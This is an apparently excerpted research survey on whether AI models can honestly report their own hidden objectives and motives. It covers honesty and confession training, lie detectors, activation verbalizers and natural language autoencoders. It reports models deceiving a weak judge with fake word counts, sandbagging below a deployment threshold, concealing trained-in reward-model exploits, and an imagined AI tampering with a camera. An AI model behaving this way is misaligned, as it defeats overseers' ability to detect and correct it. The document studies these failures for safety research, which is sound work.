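*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit to a hidden objective. The training data had 770 examples, made from 385 high-school-level factual questions that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In every example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on both the answer and the honest reply, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, it answered falsely 39% of the time. When asked whether its answer was true, it replied correctly 96% of the time.

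They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and orders to keep it secret. In one, the model had to arrange travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. Afterward they asked it whether it had a secret objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of admissions that are true with the share of hidden objectives admitted, and equals 1 only if both are 100%. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 and the trained model scored 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of an objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

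These large effects show almost nothing about self-knowledge, because the objective was in the model's instructions and the model only had to repeat it. The model admitted the objective whether or not it had achieved it, so it was reporting its instructions rather than its actions. F1 was still 0.90 when the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks and the trained version answered the questions about them. A model could therefore make these admissions for another model, given the same text.

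Part of the effect may come from weaker instruction-following rather than honesty. The training reduced how often the model followed its standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%. A model that follows its instructions less often will also be less likely to keep a secret when instructed to. Li, Phuong and Tan think this contributed to the result but probably doesn't explain most of it.

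Their most useful experiment here separates truth from belief. They collected hard exam questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave wrong answers, usually the same one, so it presumably believed that answer. In one training set, the model learned to call its wrong answer false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, and the effect on hidden objectives mostly disappeared. In another set, it learned to call the wrong answer true, as it believed, and much of the effect returned. So the habit that carries over seems to be saying what one believes.

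This could be a problem for self-prediction training. If the essay assistant sincerely believes that it treats all writers alike, it doesn't believe the label "I favor users' work", even though the label is true. Training on such labels might teach it to say things about itself that it doesn't believe. Perhaps the problem would go away if the assistant came to believe the label after enough examples. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the exam questions concerned facts about the world, not the model.

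### Confessions with a separate reward

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and objectives that its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes anything it was uncertain about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

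One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which fooled a weak judge. In its confession, it admitted the counts were wrong. When OpenAI trained the model against this judge, its answers became more deceptive, but it eventually confessed nearly every time it had missed the word counts.

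Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model's confession can be honest even when its answer isn't. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more often than that. Honest confessions are also easy to check, because the model can point to what it did. But a judge is likely to miss some violations, such as a motive that nobody suspects. If the judge would miss a violation 99% of the time, leaving it out is the better strategy unless the judge accepts honest confessions even more often than that.

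Across evaluations that tempt a model to misbehave, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess. That appears to be a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of its responses, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. Almost all of the failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake.

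This is reassuring about models that hide their misbehavior but discouraging about models that don't recognize it. Barak and colleagues confirm that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. An assistant that flatters without knowing it would list "judge the essay fairly" among its objectives and sincerely report that it had complied.

The same follow-up compares a newer version of the model before and after confession training. Training made the model more likely to identify its misbehavior as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The training may therefore have made the model more thorough rather than less deceptive. Evaluations that encourage cheating don't necessarily encourage lying about it afterward, so there may have been few lies to correct.

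Results got worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging. The model had been told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, but the motive matters most to a developer who wants to know why a model acts as it does. The researchers also warn that a model might confess honestly when developers ask about something, but not about things they didn't think to ask.

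Further training can also change how often a model admits its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that already reported many of its failures on arithmetic puzzles, then trained it in 20 separate runs that rewarded only correct solutions. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny rounding differences in the computation were enough to produce a similar spread. OpenAI's method does reward admissions, so it may be more stable. But a developer who teaches a model to be candid and then trains it on something else can't assume it will stay candid.

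### Could honesty training reveal an unknown motive?

The argument for honesty training is that a model may have self-knowledge it doesn't report. Assistants learn to present themselves as helpful and harmless, and untrained models often estimate their rate of misconduct at zero regardless of how they behave. If some of these denials are habits that hide partial knowledge, removing the habit would let the models report what they know. In a similar case, Gemma reported injected concepts far more often after researchers removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests.

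In the most relevant experiment, from *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude models to admit to deceptive instructions and earlier lies, then tested them in five situations where they had previously been dishonest. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers added a prompt encouraging honesty. One situation used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. This model improved least overall, but honesty training brought its honesty rate to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting.

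The honesty examples contained nothing about this model's goal, so they can't have taught it what to say. In one reply it correctly named odd habits such as recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, which it probably didn't guess. So the model had some knowledge that its denials had concealed, though it is unclear how much. The same reply also contains the common knowledge that reward models have biases, and a claim that the model has an instruction to maintain "an air of mystery" about its workings, which may be a garbled memory of its concealment training or an invention. Wang and colleagues doubt how well the model understands its goal, so they can't say what the highest attainable score would be.

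This model was also trained on documents describing the biases before it learned to exploit them. That may matter, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that AuditBench models confessed more readily when they had learned their hidden behavior from documents than from example conversations. A document gives a model a description it can repeat, rather than only an example to imitate. A motive that emerged from raters' scores would come with no such description.

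The case against honesty training is that it could produce confident, sincere errors. A model that has learned to own up when asked may own up to things that aren't true, and if it doesn't know the answer, it can't notice the mistake. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that even an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training to conceal things and gaming of evaluations. Rewards could make this worse. OpenAI's judge doesn't need the ground truth about what happened, which works well if the model can point to evidence in its answer. An unknown motive leaves no such evidence, so the judge can only reward a plausible story.

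False denials could do more damage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful aim, and 60 of those 100 know it. If all 1,000 deny having one, a model that denies it still has a 10% chance of being harmful. Perfect honesty training would make the 60 confess, leaving 940 denials, of which 40, or about 4.3%, would be false. More honesty training would not lower that rate, because the 40 models don't know about their aim, and developers might trust them more for having been through the training.

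Neither side has much direct evidence, since no experiment has used an aim that arose by accident. The results so far support trying honesty training, because it takes few resources and some models withhold information they have. But these results give no reason to expect it to work on a model that has never represented its aim in words.

### Separating ignorance from concealment

The simplest way to test whether a model knows something it won't admit is to ask again after removing its reason to lie. Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that Claude got right when they asked neutrally but wrong when the user seemed to want the answer for a crime, so Claude must have known the answers. This test works less well for motives, because nobody knows how to remove the reason to lie from a model that has learned to deny its aim in every context.

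Researchers can also look for knowledge that a model uses without being asked about it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained by others to lie or hide something, and found only limited evidence that most of them believed anything other than what they said. They note that a model trained to claim the sky is green might sincerely believe it, or might say it by reflex. They therefore trained 13 models that mention the hidden fact in their reasoning but deny it in their answers, and checked that the fact also influenced the models' work on unrelated tasks. Some had to conceal that they knew the user's gender, for instance, but it still affected their replies to 60% to 78% of new prompts.

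To test whether an assistant knows it is motivated to flatter users, the task has to require that knowledge, because the motive can affect its behavior whether or not it knows about it. Developers could ask the assistant whether it or another model should grade a contest, with accuracy as the only aim. If it regularly chose the other model for contests its user had entered and itself for the rest, yet denied favoring users, that would suggest it knew about its flattery and was hiding it. If it chose itself every time, it more likely didn't know, although a model hiding its flattery might do the same.

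Researchers can also give a model either the missing information or an opening to speak, and see which helps. Feng and colleagues inserted the paragraph break that normally came before an admission of failure, and their models admitted failure more often and more consistently. Adding a note that the answer was wrong didn't further improve consistency, so lack of information was probably not the main obstacle. On a different puzzle, the models rarely recognized failure until the researchers added examples of checking to their training, which suggests they hadn't known they were failing. The researchers stress that silence alone doesn't show whether a model is unaware of its failure or just doesn't admit it.

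Lie detectors are weakest where developers would need them most, on models that have been trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that rely on a model's activations or output probabilities. When a prompt told models to lie, the detectors' median accuracy was 81% to 85%, against 50% for guessing. It fell to between 50% and 65% when the models had been trained to lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still scored 82%, but the researchers had built these models to state their hidden beliefs there. If a detector finds no lie in the essay assistant's denial, the assistant may not know that it flatters, or it may have learned to deny it in a way the detector can't pick up.

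## Labels or internals: what a trained report depends on

After training, an assistant that says "I favor my users' work" may be right because the favoritism itself affects its answer, or because the wording of the question triggers an answer it learned from its training labels. Scoring the answer can't distinguish these cases, since it is correct in both.

### Two routes to one answer

Suppose developers find that the essay assistant favors users' love poems and cover letters but not their lab reports. They train two copies to report whether they favor each kind of writing, using the labels "yes", "yes" and "no". In copy A, the internal signal that makes it judge a user's cover letter leniently also makes it more likely to report "yes". Copy B has only learned which answer goes with which kind of writing. If each copy gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, both have a loss of −ln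 0.9, or about 0.105, per question, so the training loss does not distinguish between them.

The developers then train both copies on examples of candid feedback about cover letters, which removes that part of the favoritism. The new training includes no questions about the assistant.

| Does it favor users'... | Training label | Behavior after the change | Copy A's report | Copy B's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
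| Love poems? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cover letters? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lab reports? | No | No | No | No |

Only the cover letters distinguish the two copies, because there the state changed while the question stayed the same. A new question, such as one about scholarship applications, would be less informative. Copy B could answer "yes" just because scholarship applications resemble cover letters, and it would often be right.

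The influence of the state on the report is

effect = P("yes" | favoritism present) − P("yes" | favoritism removed), for the same question

If copy A's probability of saying "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the effect is 0.8, while the effect for copy B is zero. Copy B is *label-tracking*, meaning that its reports depend on associations learned from training labels and not on the state they are meant to describe. A real model could fall anywhere between the two copies. Label-tracking is one form of causal bypassing, which can also happen without labels, for instance when a model has read a description of itself. Both copies' reports depend on the model's internals in a loose sense, since memorized labels are stored in the weights too, but only copy A's reports depend on the particular state that produces the behavior.

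### A camera and a diamond

An older version of this problem concerns knowledge of the outside world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI picks actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it shows the diamond even after a thief has taken it. The predictor must have information about the tampering, or it couldn't forecast the false picture. Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

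The obvious method, training the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answer, could produce either of two very different reporters. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* infers from the forecast video what a person watching it would believe. They give the same answers throughout training, but when the tampering is too well hidden for people to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who write the labels make any mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces them.

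Better labels would help. For example, the person who carries out the tampering could write them, since that person would know about tricks that fool an observer. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing complicated reporters, since simulating a person seems harder than looking up a fact. However, if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translating its representation into human terms could be harder than simulating a person. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so they haven't shown that a reporter would usually be a human simulator.

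### Where self-reports differ

If the essay assistant were a translator, it would describe its own favoritism, while a labeler-predictor would predict what the testers recorded. The comparison with the diamond case is useful, but it makes self-reports about behavior look harder than they are. The diamond labels come from human judgment, which clever tampering can fool, whereas the "70%" label comes from counting replies. If the count is accurate, the testers' findings match what the assistant does, so predicting them does no harm.

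This holds only if the assistant predicts what the testers would find *now*. Copy B repeats what they found before its behavior changed. To predict a fresh count after an unannounced change, copy B would need some information about its current state. Measured behavior can also mislead if the assistant acts differently when it recognizes a test. If self-prediction training itself changes the assistant's behavior, the labels become outdated, and training then penalizes copy A for describing itself correctly.

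Self-reports are harder in another respect. The predictor needs information about tampering to make its predictions, so that information is there to be translated. But the assistant can favor its users without representing anywhere that it does so, and in that case it may have only the labels to learn from. Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to plain facts about the world and set aside questions about what an AI is trying to do, which are the questions developers would most like to ask.

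### Tests that separate the routes

| Test | If the report follows the state | If it follows the labels | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the behavior without new labels | It changes to match | It stays the same | Another model could guess the change |
| Shuffle the labels | Training transfers poorly to new topics | The model memorizes them as easily as true ones | General knowledge helps only with true labels |
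| Make some labels wrong | New, similar topics get true answers | New, similar topics get wrong answers | Any model can memorize the wrong labels |
| Alter an internal state | It changes in the right direction | It stays the same | The alteration may directly produce the words |
| Remove incidental cues from the training data | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls | Some cues may remain |

The first test is the most direct. Binder and colleagues ran a version of it without a second model for comparison, and GPT-4o's predictions mostly followed its new behavior. A stricter version would change several behaviors in different directions. The developers could remove the assistant's favoritism toward cover letters, add favoritism toward lab reports and leave its treatment of love poems unchanged. If the further training had only erased the labels the assistant had learned or made it answer "no"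 more often, its reports wouldn't match all three behaviors.

Shuffling the labels shows how much of a training score can be explained by memory. If the assistant learns another assistant's labels as quickly as its own, its score on the training questions is no evidence of self-knowledge. The two sets of labels must then be compared on new topics, where training on the true labels should help more. True labels might also help because they match what most assistants do, so it is better to use labels that record how this assistant differs from others. Singh and colleagues also used shuffled labels to test whether models were relying on the meaning of sentences.

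Results from training on deliberately wrong labels are easy to misinterpret, because enough training can make a model recite anything. Suppose the developers mislabel 10 topics out of 50. If the assistant repeats those 10 errors, the developers learn little. If it makes the same errors on similar topics outside the training set, it is generalizing from the labels and ignoring its own behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues ran a version of this test by accident when their model's behavior drifted and its labels became outdated. As long as they limited the drift, the model mostly described its current behavior rather than what the labels said.

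A report that changes when researchers alter an internal state doesn't necessarily describe that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state. A reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit what a person could see. Its answers would then change with the state without describing it. So if the essay assistant's report does describe its favoritism, reducing the favoritism should lower the rate it reports, increasing the favoritism should raise it, and the assistant's actual treatment of essays should change correspondingly.

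Training data can teach a model to describe a behavior while teaching the behavior itself. For example, a model that learns to choose the cheapest home from replies that mention "my rule of always picking the cheapest" also practices describing that rule. When Shenoy and colleagues built models for their introspection adapter, they rewrote replies to remove such explicit references. They also added examples in which the trigger for a behavior was absent or different, and mixed in ordinary conversations. These precautions make it less likely that the adapter merely detects leftover wording, but they don't rule out every shared trace of how the models were made.

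### Descriptions that come from the reader

Researchers can test this dependence more directly by giving activations to a model and asking it to describe them. The model that writes the description is called the *verbalizer*, and the model that the activations come from is the *target*. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether these descriptions contain any information about the target beyond its input text.

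The researchers tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into an untrained verbalizer, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about all the activations at one layer. The questions were about simple facts, such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and no activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
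|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A verbalizer could therefore get these scores by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct text from activations, then asked an ordinary Llama the questions using only the reconstructed text. The Llama did about as well as LIT overall.

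For a better test, they needed facts that the target knew and the verbalizer didn't. They invented people with favorite foods, sports and countries of origin, and trained targets on their biographies. In one version the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the names. In another they shuffled the facts, and in a third both names and facts were fantasy. These are the results for country of origin with Llama:

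| Version | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the names | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Shuffled facts | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Fantasy names and facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% is weak evidence of access to the target's knowledge, because the facts in that test matched the names and could have been guessed from them. When the verbalizer was given activations from a target that had learned shuffled facts, its answers fitted the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones. In the fantasy version, both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact, although the target had learned them.

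The researchers then did the reverse, training the verbalizer on fantasy facts that the target had never seen. LIT gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, though a faithful translation would have contained none of these facts. Some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers and guessing among ten would succeed 10% of the time. But the higher scores suggest that, as with copy B, a name in the activation led the verbalizer to recall a fact it had stored itself.

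These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters. When the target and verbalizer had both learned fantasy facts, a simple probe trained on the target's activations recovered only 18% to 38% of the facts, about the same as LIT. The negative results may therefore have occurred because the facts were hard to read from those activations by any method.

### A reward for reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, seem to avoid the problem by doing without correct answers. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimizes the average of

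‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. It is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy, and their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training still starts with labels. Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on Claude's summaries of the text preceding each activation. The formula doesn't require the later descriptions to be true, or even readable.

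Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why a good reconstruction is weak evidence for an explanation. Suppose a description says that a state becomes active on words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, which may be enough to reconstruct it, while the second says what the state does. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed activation, whether or not the claim was true.

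Their paper has no experiments, but Anthropic's results partly support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the score depends somewhat on accuracy. The trend was noisy, though, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, which researchers can check, not about what the model was doing with it.

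The best evidence for the descriptions comes from interventions. At the end of the first line of a couplet, an NLA described Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. In another case, they changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and the model gave odd numbers more often. They read this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like an extra sentence in the prompt, which would affect the choice whether or not the original state was a belief.

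*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) ran the wrong-label test on NLAs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, every starting summary ended with a remark that Carthage must be destroyed. Reconstruction training removed the remark within the first 12% of the run. In another, Claude wrote deliberately implausible starting summaries. The finished NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as one started from sensible summaries (0.68 against 0.70), but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the other.

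The reward therefore removed uninformative words but left false claims in place. One likely reason is that even the implausible summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which may be enough for a good reconstruction. Plausibility is Claude's judgment of whether a claim fits the text, since nobody has the ground truth about the underlying computation. Both NLAs did poorly on this measure, while Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims despite a lower reconstruction score.

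### Rewarding the expected answer

Stronger training on correct labels reinforces whatever produces matching answers, even if those answers don't depend on the state. When some labels are wrong, training can favor predicting the labels over reporting the state. Suppose 5 of every 100 labels are wrong because the testers never recognize flattery phrased as mild criticism. A perfectly self-aware assistant would match 95% of the labels, and it could match the rest only by learning to repeat the testers' errors.

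Random errors are less dangerous, because an assistant can memorize them but can't extend them to new questions. Developers could estimate how often their labels are wrong by repeating some measurements with a better method, and be suspicious of a held-out score higher than that error rate allows.

Rewards based on a judge's opinion raise the same problem. Shenoy and colleagues' second training stage rewards reports that a judge rates as close to the known behavior. This is reasonable when researchers implanted the behavior, but if the judge had only an expectation, the training would reward the expected report. The model would learn to deny hidden flaws if the judge assumed most assistants were harmless, or to confess to them if the judge was looking for them. False confessions are a particular risk for adapters that already produce false positives.

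### Labels that nobody can check

Every test that distinguishes a report that follows the model's internal state from one that follows the labeler's guess needs a known fact about the model. Researchers can remove favoritism and confirm by counting that it is gone, but they can't remove an aim they haven't identified or confirm that a label for it is wrong. Both kinds of report about such an aim can therefore look convincing indefinitely.

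In work on evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to find signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They couldn't observe the suspicion itself, so they checked the measure indirectly by varying things that should affect suspicion, such as how realistic the prompts were. The NLA measure changed as they had predicted, and it flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But they point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested. Researchers could try to separate that belief from a response to artificial-looking prompts by using an artificial-looking prompt that the model has good reason to think is real.

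The strongest results on hidden aims come from models in which researchers planted the aim. AI investigators with an NLA found the root cause of one such model's misbehavior more often than investigators with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data that caused it. Researchers can't check the investigators' conclusion in the same way for a model in ordinary use, because it has no planted aim to compare it with.

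Christiano and colleagues consider testing a reporter for consistency by comparing its answers across cases that differ only in how obvious the tampering is. A human simulator would report tampering in the obvious case and deny it in the other, and this inconsistency would expose it. But a reporter trained under this check could learn to give consistent answers instead of true ones.

A better approach is to test the report by the predictions it supports. Šekrst and Geld suggest crediting a description in proportion to how many of its predictions about altered situations come true. If the essay assistant says it aims for approval, developers could give a different model that statement, and nothing else about the assistant, and ask how the assistant would treat a user who respects only harsh critics. They could do the same with the rival statement that it aims to help writers, then compare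 both sets of predictions with what the assistant does. The predictions should come from a different model because the assistant might predict its own behavior correctly by simulating it, even if the aim it stated was wrong. The developers would also have to keep some situations out of training, because once they reward the assistant for stating aims that fit the results, those results become labels too.
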